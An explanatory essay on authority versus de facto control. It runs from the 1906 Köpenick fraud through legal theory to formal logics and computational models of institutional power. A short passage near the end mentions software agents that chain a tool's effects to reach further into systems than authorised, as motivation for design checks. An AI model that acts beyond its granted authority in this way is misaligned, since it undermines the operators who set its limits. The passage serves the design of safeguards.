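# Void acts, de facto control and the seizure of institutional power

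## Authority to act and the ability to act

Institutional power, or authority in everyday language, is the capacity that an institution's rules give certain people to change facts within the institution by performing a certain act. A registrar can marry a couple, a parliament can enact a statute, and the owner of a car can transfer ownership of it. Having authority is different from being able to get one's way. A burglar can empty a house without coming to own anything in it, and a general can surround a parliament without having the authority to dissolve it. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied this difference, and computer scientists encountered it when they began to write rules for societies of software agents. It matters most when someone without authority gains so much control over an institution that its members start to treat that person's orders as binding.

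### The Captain of Köpenick

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker with a long criminal record and no military service, stopped a party of soldiers in the north of Berlin. He was wearing the uniform of a captain in the First Foot Guards, which he had pieced together second-hand from several dealers. Schneider (2022), in *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism*, describes how Voigt collected two small detachments returning from guard duty, ten men in all, told them he was acting on the kaiser's instructions, and took them to Köpenick, a small city on the south-eastern outskirts. There he posted guards at the entrances of the city hall and arrested the mayor and the chief municipal secretary. He sent the mayor and the city treasurer under guard to the Neue Wache, the main guardhouse in central Berlin, and then left with the city's cash.

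Retellings disagree about how much Voigt took. The reason is clear from the Berlin court's judgment, which *Der „Hauptmann von Köpenick“ ein Hangtäter?* (Rosenau, 2010) reprints in full. The account books showed 4,002.37 marks, and Voigt signed a receipt for 4,000.70. But the treasurer had mistakenly counted 443.25 marks' worth of redeemed interest coupons, which Voigt left behind, so he carried out 3,557.45 marks. When the police arrested him ten days later, they found 2,788 marks of it. He had spent 183.50 marks on civilian clothes on the evening of the crime.

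Nobody in Köpenick had seen Voigt's commission, and hardly anybody asked to see it. Schneider points out that the army's manual counted every officer as a soldier's superior, and a soldier who talked back risked arrest. Under a royal order of 1855, the police were to accept the uniform alone as proof of an officer's standing. But the mayor, Georg Langerhans, a trained lawyer who had co-edited a handbook of Prussian law, asked more than once to see the arrest order. "These troops here are my authorization!" Voigt told him. The treasurer tried to get the mayor's consent before closing the accounts. According to the judgment, Voigt had already announced that he had taken over the city's administration, and he now told the treasurer to follow his instructions, not the arrested mayor's.

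Legally, Langerhans remained mayor throughout his arrest, and the administration of Köpenick had passed to nobody. When the carriages reached the Neue Wache, the commandant of Berlin hurried over from his nearby office to apologise, and the prisoners soon went free. No court had to annul the arrest before their release, but the money was already gone.

A real captain could have given orders to the ten soldiers, but he would have lacked authority for most of what Voigt used them to do. Neither the criminal code nor the military code seems to have allowed the army to arrest a civilian in this way, and Schneider thinks Langerhans probably knew this. The court also held that only the treasurer's own superiors could order an audit of the cash.

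### Institutional facts and counts-as rules

That Voigt carried two bags out of a building is a physical fact, but Langerhans was mayor only under a set of rules. The American philosopher John Searle called facts that depend on rules in this way institutional facts, and he gave the rules a general form: X counts as Y in context C. Writers on formal models of institutions use much the same formula, "A counts as B in institution s", and have worked out a logic for it. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give examples in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*. A raised hand counts as a bid at an auction, a letter with a particular form of words counts as an offer, and banging the table with a wooden mallet counts as declaring a meeting closed.

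The effect of an act can depend on who performs it. Banging the mallet closes a meeting if the person holding it has the power to close the meeting, but not if a visitor picks it up, though the visitor's bang may have other effects. Artikis and colleagues therefore distinguish between making a bid and making a valid bid. Saying that someone "made a bid" may mean only that the person signalled an intention to bid. Saying that the bid was valid means that the person had the power to make it at that moment and that the price on the table changed.

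Voigt's words to the mayor were a signal of this sort. "You are under arrest" counts as an arrest only when the right official says it on the right grounds, and Voigt was a shoemaker. His words did have consequences under Prussian law, though not the ones he announced. The court convicted him of performing acts reserved for holders of public office and of unlawfully depriving three men of their liberty. To decide what kind of forgery his receipt was, the judges had to ask what a real captain's signature could have done. Giving receipts for money was not part of an officer's official duties, so they classed the receipt as a forged private document rather than a forged public one.

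### Rights, permissions and powers

The word "power" can refer to the force of an army or the legal authority behind a signature, which causes much confusion. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several ideas that lawyers had grouped together as "rights". A right, in his strict sense, is a claim against someone else, who has a matching duty. A permission, which he called a privilege, is the absence of a duty to refrain. A legal power is a person's ability to change legal relations by a voluntary act. Anyone whose legal position the act can change is under what Hohfeld called a liability, and anyone who lacks the power is under a disability.

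A car's owner has a right that other people leave the car alone, a permission to drive it, and a power to sell it. Driving the car ordinarily changes nobody's legal position, but selling it transfers the right, the permission and the power to the buyer.

*Legal Powers*, by Diver, defines a legal power in much the same way, as the ability of a legal subject to achieve an intended legal effect, and contrasts it with physical, political and technological power. The conditions on a legal power, which Diver takes from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, specify who may act, with what capacity or office, in what circumstances, by what procedure and what act, and in respect of whom. Voigt held no office. When Langerhans asked for the arrest order, he was testing the procedure, the one condition he could check from his desk.

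Ability is what an agent can in fact bring about, whatever the rules say. Artikis and colleagues specify physical capability, institutional power and permission as different layers of a rule-governed system, and they insist that power and permission have no standard relation. Some systems permit agents to do whatever they have the power to do, while in others it makes sense to forbid an act without removing the power to do it. The table sets out the combinations most common in ordinary life. In it, "ability" means being able to perform the outward act, such as handing over the goods or saying the words.

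| Ability | Permission | Institutional power | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The chair of a club bangs the mallet at the end of the agenda, and the meeting is over. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A shop assistant, told to give no discounts, sells a coat at half price. The customer owns the coat and the assistant is in trouble. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A child at play pronounces two friends married. Nobody objects, and nobody is married. |
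| Yes | No | No | A thief sells a stolen bicycle. The buyer rides away on it, but in most legal systems it still belongs to the first owner. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A registered voter sits in a stalled train until the polls close. |

A shop assistant who sells a coat against the owner's orders and a thief who sells a stolen bicycle both break a rule, and in both cases a buyer leaves with the goods. The shop owner can dismiss the assistant but cannot demand the coat back from the customer, because the assistant had the power to sell it. The thief had no power to sell the bicycle, so its owner can reclaim it from whoever has it. A prohibition makes an act punishable, while a lack of power makes it ineffective within the institution. Neither physically prevents the buyer from riding the bicycle away.

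Like the thief, Voigt was able to do what he did, but the law forbade it and he had no power to give it legal effect.

### Void and voidable, de facto and de jure

A void act is meant to have an institutional effect but has none, because the person who did it lacked the power. A voidable act is also defective, but it has its effect until a competent body sets it aside. Diver gives the example of a car found, some time after the sale, to have a serious hidden defect. The buyer can ask to have the contract cancelled, but it stands until it is cancelled.

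In theory, a voidable act stays in effect if nobody challenges it, while a void act needs no challenge because there is nothing to cancel. In practice, as Diver also notes, people may treat a void act as valid until someone realises something is wrong. Courts have also found the distinction much harder to maintain than the definitions suggest.

Köpenick behaved this way for an afternoon. The police managed the crowd outside on Voigt's behalf, and one of their sergeants fetched the carriages. The treasurer held a bag open while Voigt filled it, then sealed it for him. The treasurer also pointed out another 62 marks set aside for the poor and asked whether to include them, but Voigt declined, saying they did not belong to the city's cash. A small newspaper a few towns away put out a special edition that reported the mayor's arrest as fact and remarked in brackets that the matter must be serious.

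The Latin terms for this division are *de jure* ("by law"), which describes what the rules recognise, and *de facto* ("in fact"), which describes what actually happens. De facto control of an institution is the ability to decide what its people, money and machines do, with or without authority. The same person normally has both authority and control, as Langerhans did on the day before the raid. For about two hours on 16 October, Voigt had de facto control of the city while Langerhans remained its de jure head.

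Under an institution's rules, an unauthorised act has no effect, but a person with enough control over those who apply the rules can change which rules are in force. An act that was void when the person did it may then look, under the new rules, like the founding act of a government.

### Why the raid stayed a fraud

Nothing of the kind happened in Köpenick, and the judgment comes close to explaining why. The court classed the taking of the money as fraud after ruling out other crimes. It ruled out robbery and theft because the treasurer had handed the cash over willingly and helped to pack it. It also ruled out extortion. The judges thought Voigt would have used force if necessary, but he didn't need to because the treasurer believed he was a real officer with orders from the kaiser.

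The same reasoning applies to almost everyone else who obeyed Voigt. The soldiers' rules required them to obey a captain, and their only mistake was believing he was one. He controlled the building because people were loyal to the system whose authority he was faking. Nobody had accepted a new rule allowing a shoemaker to arrest a mayor, so once the truth came out, the rules that had led people to obey him gave them reason to stop.

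Langerhans is a partial exception. He noticed that the uniform did not quite meet regulations and told his wife that the man was probably mentally ill, perhaps an officer on leave. He still went to Berlin. There were armed soldiers at his door, and they may have influenced him more than the uniform did. But Voigt had also deceived the soldiers, and he had no force of his own. If the ten men had learned who he was, he would have been alone with only a sabre.

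The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. In its example, the judges are part of what constitutes the US Supreme Court, while citizens' acceptance of the court's authority is needed to maintain it. A usurper who wants to take over an institution, and not just its money, has to get people to accept his authority instead. He needs officials who follow him even though they know he has no authority under the old rules, and he needs enough of them that people generally stop obeying those rules. The jurist Hans Kelsen later built an account of revolution on this last condition. There is no sign that Voigt had even one follower who knew he lacked authority.

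Voigt also held only one building, while the army command, the courts and the crown carried on as before. When city councillors tried to ask the district administrator and the commandant's headquarters in Berlin about the "military occupation" of their city hall, both at first thought the inquiry was a practical joke. On 1 December 1906 the court sentenced Voigt to four years in prison, and in August 1908 the kaiser pardoned him. Müller (2002), in *Journalistische Vermittlung und ihre Aneignung*, sees the pardon as a curious exchange, because Voigt had usurped the monarch's "highest command" and was then freed by a genuine "highest order".

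Voigt did not want a new order either. He said at his trial that he had come for a blank passport and had decided to keep the money only at the end. The judges found this wholly unbelievable, partly because he had not looked for passport forms while he held the building. On either account, he wanted something that was valuable only because of the existing state, either money that a Berlin tailor would accept or papers that a border guard would honour.

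Some of Voigt's contemporaries saw that a similar method might serve a larger purpose. Müller reports a piece in the *Berliner Tageblatt*, a liberal daily, which imagined the socialist leader August Bebel putting on a general's uniform, picking up some soldiers on the road and marching the chancellor off to Spandau. That was a joke and still involved deception, but a 1910 speech in the Reichstag came closer to a real seizure of power. The conservative deputy Elard von Oldenburg-Januschau declared that the kaiser must be able at any moment to tell a lieutenant to take ten men and shut the parliament down. Voigt also had ten men, but the lieutenant's would have known whose orders they were carrying out. If the rest of the army had supported them, the deputies could not have counted on a commandant at the Neue Wache to apologise and release them.

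## How formal models cancel an unauthorised act

Langerhans stayed mayor of Köpenick because no rule of Prussian law turned a shoemaker's words into an arrest. Lawyers can reach that result without special notation, but computer scientists needed something more exact when they began to plan markets in which software agents with different owners would trade. The program that runs such a market has to work out which of the messages it receives bind somebody, so its designers have to specify when an act has its intended effect.

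### Jones and Sergot's logic

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave the first formal account in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). It uses separate notation for what a person does, for "counts as", and for what an institution recognises.

The operator E, which comes from earlier work in the logic of agency, represents action. EₓA means "x brings it about that A". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, list the principles that almost all versions of the operator share. If x brings it about that A, then A is the case. Nobody brings about a logical truth, such as that it is either raining or not raining. Someone who brings about A and also brings about B brings about both together. Sergot points out in *Normative Positions*, a survey of this kind of logic, that the operator does not specify how someone produced a result, or even whether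 they meant to. If the chair of a meeting accidentally knocks the mallet onto the table, the chair has still brought it about that the mallet struck the table.

E covers only successful actions, so Governatori and Rotolo use a second operator, H, for attempts, which may fail. Voigt attempted to put the mayor under lawful arrest. He got the mayor into a carriage to Berlin, but the arrest was not lawful.

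The conditional A ⇒ₛ B reads "A counts as B in institution s". Together with E it can express institutional power. If a is the chair, the rule is:

Eₐ bang ⇒ₛ Eₐ closed

When *a* causes the mallet to bang, this counts in *s* as *a* closing the meeting. The rule gives this power only to *a*.

Finally, DₛA means that institution s recognises A. This operator separates what is officially the case from what is actually happening. Grossi and Jones set out the axioms for ⇒ₛ and Dₛ in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, and the table gives the main ones.

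| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| If B and C are provably equivalent, A ⇒ₛ B gives A ⇒ₛ C, and likewise for equivalents of A | Rewording a rule does not change it. |
| ((A ⇒ₛ B) ∧ (A ⇒ₛ C)) → (A ⇒ₛ (B ∧ C)) | If an act counts as two things, it counts as both together. |
| ((A ⇒ₛ B) ∧ (C ⇒ₛ B)) → ((A ∨ C) ⇒ₛ B) | If either of two acts counts as B, then doing one or the other counts as B. |
| ((A ⇒ₛ B) ∧ (B ⇒ₛ C)) → (A ⇒ₛ C) | Rules chain. If a bang counts as closing the meeting, and closing it counts as ending the debate, the bang counts as ending the debate. |
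| (A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B) | Every counts-as rule is one of the institution's constraints. |
| (A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → DₛA) | If an act falls under a counts-as rule and someone performs it, the institution recognises that it happened. |
| Dₛ(A → B) → (DₛA → DₛB) | The institution recognises what follows from the things it recognises. |
| ¬Dₛ⊥ | The institution never recognises a contradiction. |

According to Grossi and Jones, later writers have hardly criticised the first four axioms, apart from the one about chaining.

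In ordinary implication, if A implies B, then A together with anything else also implies B. Jones and Sergot deliberately left this principle out of their logic for counts-as rules. Suppose a registrar has the power to marry a couple by performing a ritual, and somebody else gets the registrar to perform it. The couple are married. If the principle held, the logic would also contain a rule under which the other person's act of influence counts as marrying them. Jones and Sergot reject this because, as they put it, "Institutional power is not transferable in that way." A person can bring about an institutional fact by controlling someone who has the power to create it, without having that power themselves.

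### What follows when the wrong person acts

Suppose the chair bangs the mallet, so that Eₐ bang is true. Given the chair's rule, it follows in four steps that the meeting is closed.

1. Dₛ Eₐ bang. The chair's act falls under a counts-as rule, so s recognises it.
2. Dₛ(Eₐ bang → Eₐ closed). The rule is one of s's constraints.
3. Dₛ Eₐ closed. This follows from the first two steps.
4. Dₛ closed. Whatever someone brings about is the case, and s recognises what follows logically from what it already recognises.

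Now suppose an intruder, i, bangs the mallet while the chair does nothing, so Eᵢ bang is true and Eₐ bang is false. The first step is no longer available, because it puts an act into the institution's record only if some rule starts from that act, and no rule starts from Eᵢ bang. The second step still holds, but it concerns what follows if the chair acts, which the chair has not done.

To rule out a cleverer proof, we need only one situation in which all the axioms hold, the intruder has banged the mallet, and s does not recognise the meeting as closed. Suppose the intruder bangs the mallet in the room, but in the official state of affairs nobody has banged anything and the meeting is open. The chair's rule is satisfied because the chair has not acted in the room or in the record. All the axioms hold and Dₛ closed is false, so Dₛ closed does not follow from the axioms and the intruder's act.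 In this situation, the institution does not recognise that there was a bang either.

The Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin described the same result in ordinary language in 1992. He wrote that failing to comply with a rule of this kind leads to "nullity", and that it is not an offence and does not bring a punishment.

The proof shows only that "closed" does not follow. To conclude that the institution recognises the meeting as open, one must also assume that a status stays the same until some rule changes it. The computer models discussed below build in this assumption.

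In Jones and Sergot's logic, an institution that recognises a bid also recognises the statement "someone made a bid or drank some water", because that follows logically from the bid. Governatori and Rotolo think an operator for institutional facts should not allow this. They describe a weaker version of D with a separate axiom, DₛEₓA → DₛA, so that the last step of the chair's proof still works. The change does not affect the intruder's case, because there even the first step of the proof is unavailable.

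An act by the right person can also fail. Grossi and Jones adapt an example from Governatori and Rotolo's later work, in which an officer pronounces a couple married because they have threatened to kill him. Under one rule, the pronouncement creates a marriage, but under a second rule, which takes priority, there is no marriage if the officer acted under threat of death. Such rules are "defeasible", meaning that further information can overturn their usual conclusion. They let a designer cancel acts done under coercion, but only if someone has written the exception beforehand and the program receives information about the threat.

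### Closing a meeting on four levels

A logic can establish what follows from one act, but a market or a meeting involves many acts in sequence. Artikis and colleagues wrote specifications that a computer can run, with rules on four levels:

- physical capability, or what an agent is able to do;
- institutional power;
- permissions, prohibitions and obligations;
- sanctions and enforcement, for agents who do what is forbidden or fail to do what they must.

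Whether an act is valid depends only on the second level. Artikis and colleagues admit that "valid" isn't an ideal word, because "valid" and "void" already have special meanings in some settings, but they could not find a neutral alternative.

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot use the Event Calculus to track how events change facts. Sergot had developed this notation with Robert Kowalski. In it, a fact holds at a given time if it held at the start or an earlier event brought it about, and nothing has ended it since. This supplies the assumption the pure logic lacked, so an open meeting stays open until an event with the right effect closes it.

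The mallet example needs only two rules in this form. Banging the mallet closes the meeting if the person who bangs it has the power to close the meeting at that moment. A person has that power while they are the chair and the meeting is open. For the other levels, suppose that anyone in the room can reach the mallet, only the chair may use it, and anyone else who uses it must leave. The table shows the state at the start and after each of two alternative events.

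| | At the start | After the chair bangs the mallet | After an intruder bangs it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mallet has struck the table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status of the meeting | Open | Closed | Open |
| Members may propose motions | Yes | No | Yes |
| The chair has the power to close the meeting | Yes | No, because it is already closed | Yes |
| The intruder has the power to close the meeting | No | No | No |
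| Penalty due | None | None | The intruder has to leave |

The intruder's bang may sound exactly like the chair's, but the chair can still carry on with the agenda and close the meeting later, without anyone having to reopen it first. The intruder's act has one institutional consequence, the penalty, but only because a separate rule imposes it. Similarly, Voigt's orders did not make him head of the city, but the court sent him to prison for giving them.

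A lack of power also works differently from a lack of ability. Artikis and Sergot's main example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods, in which a customer can send a payment order only if there is enough money available. If the log of events contains a payment order that the customer was not able to send, the program treats the log as inconsistent. If the log contains an act done without power, the log is still correct, because the act took place, but the status it was meant to change remains the same.

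Designers may prefer to prevent forbidden acts altogether. Artikis and colleagues describe two ways to do this in an automated auction. The system can block the transmission of a forbidden bid, which takes away the bidder's ability to send it. Alternatively, the designers can change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect, which takes away the bidder's power to make it. Both are forms of regimentation, which means enforcing a rule by making it impossible to break. Artikis and colleagues think opportunities for regimentation are usually very limited, so their fourth level includes sanctions.

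### Signals, powers and events

Like "made a bid", the phrase "closed the meeting" can describe either the attempt or the result. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, a language for writing such rules, gives the two separate names. "X signals α" means that X makes an attempt at the act α, successful or not, and "X:α" means that X performs it successfully. The rule connecting them has this form:

(X signals α) counts as (X:α) if certain conditions hold

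An agent then has the power to do α, by definition, when this rule applies to them. In Sergot's example, ten-year-old Jeremy offers to sell his father's car to Alex. Jeremy has signalled an offer, but a child has no power to make one, so Alex has nothing to accept. Jeremy's father can also forbid him to try. That prohibition applies to the signal, so it makes sense even though the offer would be void.

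Sergot also lets a single event have two sets of effects, one from what it physically is and one from what it counts as. A birth makes the parents happy, and it also counts as the acquisition of citizenship if one of them is a citizen. If neither is, only the first effect occurs. In this language, an act without power can therefore keep all its physical effects and lose only those that depended on its counting as something else.

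InstAL, a language that Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget developed at the University of Bath, makes power a condition for an institutional event to occur. It distinguishes events in the outside world from events that the institution's rules generate. A rule might specify that a certain person banging the gavel generates a closing of the meeting. When that person bangs the gavel, the program checks whether the current state includes the power for the closing. If it does, the closing occurs and other rules then change the meeting's status. Otherwise, the closing doesn't occur, and the rules that depend on it aren't triggered. The program checks permission separately, and an event that occurs without permission generates a violation but still has its other effects.

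Artikis and colleagues would say the intruder closed the meeting invalidly, whereas in InstAL no closing occurred. The meeting's status is the same either way. But InstAL's version makes it easy to see how one missing power can stop a whole series of consequences, since each institutional event must occur before it can generate the next.

### Classification and constitution

These languages treat a counts-as rule as something that takes an act and produces a new fact, but not every such rule looks like that. In *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers contrast "bikes count as vehicles", which classifies something that already exists, with the rule that a raised hand counts as a bid, where raising the hand seems to create the bid.

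Davide Grossi and several colleagues have distinguished several readings of "counts as", which Grossi and Jones compare in their survey. On the simplest reading, the rule is a classification, meaning that in context c every situation of type A is also of type B. On the strongest, the rule is constitutive, meaning that it belongs to a set of rules that together define the context, and that the link between A and B does not hold in general. A constitutive rule always implies the corresponding classification, but the reverse does not always hold.

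The classificatory reading brings back the principle that Jones and Sergot left out. If every ritual by the registrar is a marriage in context c, then so is every ritual that somebody pressured the registrar into performing. This may be correct about which couples are married, but it is misleading as an account of who had the power to marry them. That power also depends on the capacity in which someone acts. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard explicitly include an agent's role when they formalise how a physical act counts as an institutional one in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*.

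The readings also support different conclusions. In Jones and Sergot's logic, one can derive from the chair's bang that institution s recognises the meeting as closed. On the constitutive reading, one can derive that the meeting is closed, but only with the extra premise that the rules defining the context are in force. Neither approach helps the intruder while the chair's rule stands, but they would treat an abandoned institution differently. With Jones and Sergot's operator, one could still work out who is king under the rules of an abolished monarchy. Grossi and colleagues' version would give no king unless the user supplied the premise that those rules apply.

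Emiliano Lorini and colleagues try to explain where that premise comes from. In their logic, A counts as B in an institution only if every group of people acting as its members accepts that A implies B. The rules therefore depend on what the members think, which the other logics leave out. The condition is very demanding, because a single dissenting group of members removes the rule, while real institutions survive a good deal of dissent.

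### What the models gain and what they assume

The most practical benefit of these models is that a program can tell which bids in an auction are valid. An auctioneer has to know which bids could win, and a record of who raised a hand doesn't show that. The software that Artikis and colleagues use can calculate each agent's current powers, permissions and obligations from the initial state and a log of events. They suggest that an agent that has just joined, or has restarted after a crash, could use the same methods to reconstruct what happened earlier.

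An intermediate status also reduces the number of rules needed, as the Danish jurist Alf Ross pointed out in 1957 and Grossi and Jones later put into numbers. Suppose there are five ways to close a meeting and eight things that follow once it is closed. Linking every act directly to every consequence takes forty rules. With the status "closed" in between, it takes thirteen, five leading to the status and eight leading from it. The status also makes an act simple to cancel. If the intruder's bang doesn't make the meeting "closed", none of the eight consequences follows, and nobody has to block them one by one.

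These gains depend on large simplifications, most of which the researchers state openly. Artikis and colleagues assume that the rules do not change while the system is running. In one of their examples, where a mapmaker agent hires explorer agents to survey for oil, the roles are fixed too, partly because changing them would slow the software down. Powers can change during a run, but only through events to which the rules already give that effect. For example, a meeting's rules might let its members elect a new chair, who then gains the power to close the meeting, but an intruder who only behaves like the chair would not gain that power, however long the behaviour continued.

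Artikis and Sergot have sensible reasons for fixing the rules in advance. Designers usually have more time and computing resources than the agents will have, and fixed rules can prevent conflicts. People can also read the rules before deciding whether to let their agents take part. Artikis and Sergot mention rules that can change during a run as work in progress. Others, including King, Dignum and Jonker, have since studied rules that modify other rules.

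Artikis and colleagues also assume a single society with a single institution. Jones and Sergot's notation is more flexible because its subscripts allow two institutions to classify the same act differently. A decree can be void under a constitution, s, but law under a junta's rules, t, without a contradiction between Dₛ and Dₜ. The logic does not predict which of the two the police will follow.

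The last assumption is that whoever acts on the official state will follow the specification that defines it. This is easier to miss because the models are designed for agents that break rules, and Artikis and colleagues expect members to cheat and ignore their obligations. In an auction, the auctioneer acts on the official state and determines which bids are valid and which can win. If an intruder controls the auctioneer, the program can still calculate the right winner while someone else receives the painting.

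Artikis and colleagues remark in brackets that a bang by someone without the power to close the meeting "may have other effects", but the institutional level does not track these effects. Suppose the members hear the intruder's bang, assume it came from the chair, and go home. The meeting is still officially open, although the room is empty. A designer could add a rule that a meeting lapses when too few members are present, and the intruder would then have ended it by getting people to leave. But the designer would have to think of that possibility in advance. The model could not represent the members' mistaken belief, because it covers only behaviour that an outsider can observe.

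They suggest that the state of a society may count as "unacceptable" if most of its members fail to meet their obligations. But its rules would stay the same even if nobody followed them. If every member began taking orders from the intruder, the program would keep listing violations of the old rules.

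## Agents that can do more than they are authorised to do

Before an automated auction opens, its designer would want to know whether any agent can do things it has no authority to do. Artikis and colleagues keep ability and power on separate levels but do not check one against the other. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make that check.

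Their main concern is software agents. An agent authorised to use a tool for one task may be able to combine the tool's effects to get further into a system than its designers intended. They cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the Hugging Face platform. They also worry about the opposite case, such as a person who has a legal right to move freely around a building but can't leave because the barriers never let them out.

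### Tokens, powers and duties

Marino and colleagues represent what agents can do as a Petri net, a diagram of a process in which several things may happen in no fixed order. The net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for actions. An action can happen when every place leading into it holds enough tokens. It uses up those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to, although some actions only need a token to be present and leave it there. An agent is able to perform an action, but does not have to, if the designer has assigned the action to that agent and the tokens currently allow it.

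A separate record lists the powers and duties in force, each belonging to a particular agent and covering one or more actions. A set of rules called the policy updates this record, and each rule specifies an action that switches a particular power or duty on or off. The record itself never moves a token.

Two tests compare the net with the record. The first, "formal institutional legitimacy", requires that an agent who can do something also has a power that covers it. The second, "operational groundedness", requires that the holder of a power or duty can exercise the power or fulfil the duty, now or after some further series of actions. A system is "aligned" if every state it can reach passes both tests.

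As Marino and colleagues acknowledge, groundedness requires only that the holder might still get to act, and somebody else may act first. Legitimacy is much stricter. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, mention smoking as something people may be permitted to do although nobody gave them a power to do it. If a designer included smoking in the net, every smoker would fail the legitimacy test. The net should therefore contain only actions that need authority, and the designer has to decide which those are.

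### The broker who can still sell

In the worked example, an owner leaves goods with a broker to sell, and the broker owes money to a creditor. The example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection left with a franchise that later changed owners. The collection's owner alleges that neither the money nor the Lego ever came back. Marino and colleagues simplify the law by assuming that if the broker becomes insolvent, the creditor may seize the goods and the broker's authority to sell ends.

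At the start, *goods* holds a token because the goods are available, and *active* holds one because nobody has ended the arrangement. A sale needs both of these tokens and a third in *instructed*, which is still empty. The broker already has the power to sell under the contract. The broker cannot use this power yet, but it passes the second test because *instructed* can still receive a token.

Next, the owner instructs the broker to sell. A token appears in *instructed*, so the broker is able to sell. The policy gives the broker a duty to sell and removes the owner's power to instruct, which could be used only once. At this point, each agent still has the power to do whatever it is able to do.

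Then the creditor has the broker declared bankrupt. Under the policy, the broker loses the power to sell and the creditor gains the power to seize the goods. But bankruptcy doesn't remove any of the tokens that a sale needs. The goods haven't moved, the instruction has already arrived, and only termination by the owner removes the token from *active*.

| | At the start | After the instruction | After the bankruptcy |
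|---|---|---|---|
| Token in *goods* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token in *active* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token in *instructed* | No | Yes | Yes |
| The broker is able to sell | No | Yes | Yes |
| The broker has the power to sell | Yes | Yes | No |
| The broker has a duty to sell | No | Yes | Yes |
| The creditor has the power to seize the goods | No | No | Yes |

The broker can now sell the goods without having the power to sell them, so the system fails the first test. The broker's duty to sell also remains, because no rule in the policy links it to bankruptcy. That duty passes the second test because the broker can still sell the goods. The broker therefore has a duty to sell the goods but no longer has the authority to do so.

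So far, the owner, the broker and the creditor have done only what they had the power to do, and the result is the same if the bankruptcy comes before the instruction. Other sequences fail the second test. If the broker sells the goods while solvent, the power to sell them remains on record after they have gone. If the creditor seizes the goods after the instruction, the broker still has a duty to sell goods that are no longer there. When the numbers of tokens, powers and duties are limited, the net has finitely many states, so a program could in principle check them all before the system goes into use. Marino and colleagues leave efficient ways of doing this to future work.

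### Why new rules leave the ability in place

Changing the policy so that bankruptcy also ends the broker's duty would tidy up the record, but the broker could still sell. Marino and colleagues prove in their first lemma that no change to the policy can alter what anyone is able to do.

Any sequence of actions that the tokens allow can also occur with the policy running. The policy updates the record of powers and duties after each action, but the record can't stop the next one, because only the tokens and the assignment of agents determine whether an action can happen. Conversely, deleting the record from any sequence that occurs with the policy running leaves a sequence that the tokens allow. The same arrangements of tokens can therefore arise with or without the policy, and the agents have the same abilities. This argument doesn't depend on what the policy contains, so replacing one policy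 with another doesn't change their abilities either.

The lemma follows almost directly from how the model is built, since the policy has no means of affecting the tokens. Actual rules can influence what people choose to do, for instance through the fear of prison, without changing what they are able to do. If a designer turns a rule into a lock or a password check, the rule becomes part of the net. The lemma is useful in practice because it makes designers say which of their rules are locks and which are only entries in a record.

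It also limits the repairs. Both tests have the form "if A, then B", so a system fails when A is true and B is false. A designer can fix the failure by removing A or supplying B.

| Failure | Repair by taking away | Repair by adding |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has an ability without the power | Change the net so that the agent can no longer act | Change the policy so that the agent has the power |
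| An agent has a power or duty that can no longer be exercised | Change the policy so that the power or duty ends | Change the net so that the agent can act again |

The policy can give the bankrupt broker a power, but by the lemma it can't take away the broker's ability to sell. Removing an unauthorised ability therefore requires changing the operational system, either by taking the action away from that agent or by adding a condition the agent has to meet first.

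### Why ability does not justify authority

Adding one rule that gives the broker the missing power would make the system pass the first test. Marino and colleagues don't accept this as a repair unless there is some independent reason for the extra authority. Otherwise, they argue, the designer may be accommodating a defect that should be corrected. In the example, the policy withdrew the broker's power so that the creditor could take the goods, and that reason is just as strong even though the broker can still sell them.

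Suppose a hospital discovers that a faulty lock lets its porters open the drug cabinet. It might decide to authorise them to open it because they are sometimes the only staff nearby in an emergency, but the faulty lock would not be a reason to do so. When Voigt told the mayor of Köpenick that his troops were his authorisation, he was offering an ability as proof of authority.

A net in which nobody can do anything passes both tests, so Marino and colleagues also require a repair to preserve the outcomes the designer wants. In the example, sale of the goods, termination by the owner and seizure by the creditor must all remain possible. They construct a repair by hand that meets these conditions. Bankruptcy, sale and termination each use up the token in *active*, and the owner can give instructions only while that token is there. Each also ends the original powers and the broker's duty, but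 bankruptcy still gives the creditor the power to seize the goods.

With this repair, a broker who has sold the goods can no longer go bankrupt, because there is only one token in *active*. No designer can arrange that for an actual broker, although the net makes sense if "bankrupt" means only a bankruptcy that affects these goods. The repair also works only if something in the world corresponds to the token, such as a warehouse check that the arrangement is still in force before the goods are released, or a password that a server can cancel. If the goods are on the broker's own shelves, changing the diagram won't stop the broker from selling them.

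Suppose nobody makes the repair and the bankrupt broker sells. The sale uses up the token in *goods*, so the creditor now has a power to seize goods that are gone. The policy also cancels the broker's duty to sell, just as it would after an authorised sale, because its rules apply to an action regardless of who performs it or what powers they have. Marino and colleagues state that the model does not determine whether an act without power has its intended institutional effect. It classifies the sale as illegitimate but does not determine whether the buyer owns the goods. Jones and Sergot's logic can address that question, as can languages such as InstAL, provided someone has specified who has the power to sell. A designer who wants to know whether the sale can happen and whether it transfers ownership needs both kinds of model.

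### Blocking an act and declaring it ineffective

Changing the net to prevent a forbidden act is a form of regimentation, a term that Jones and Sergot introduced in 1993. Artikis and colleagues describe two forms of regimentation for an auction. One changes the net by blocking forbidden bids, and the other redefines what counts as a valid bid, which changes only what the institution recognises.

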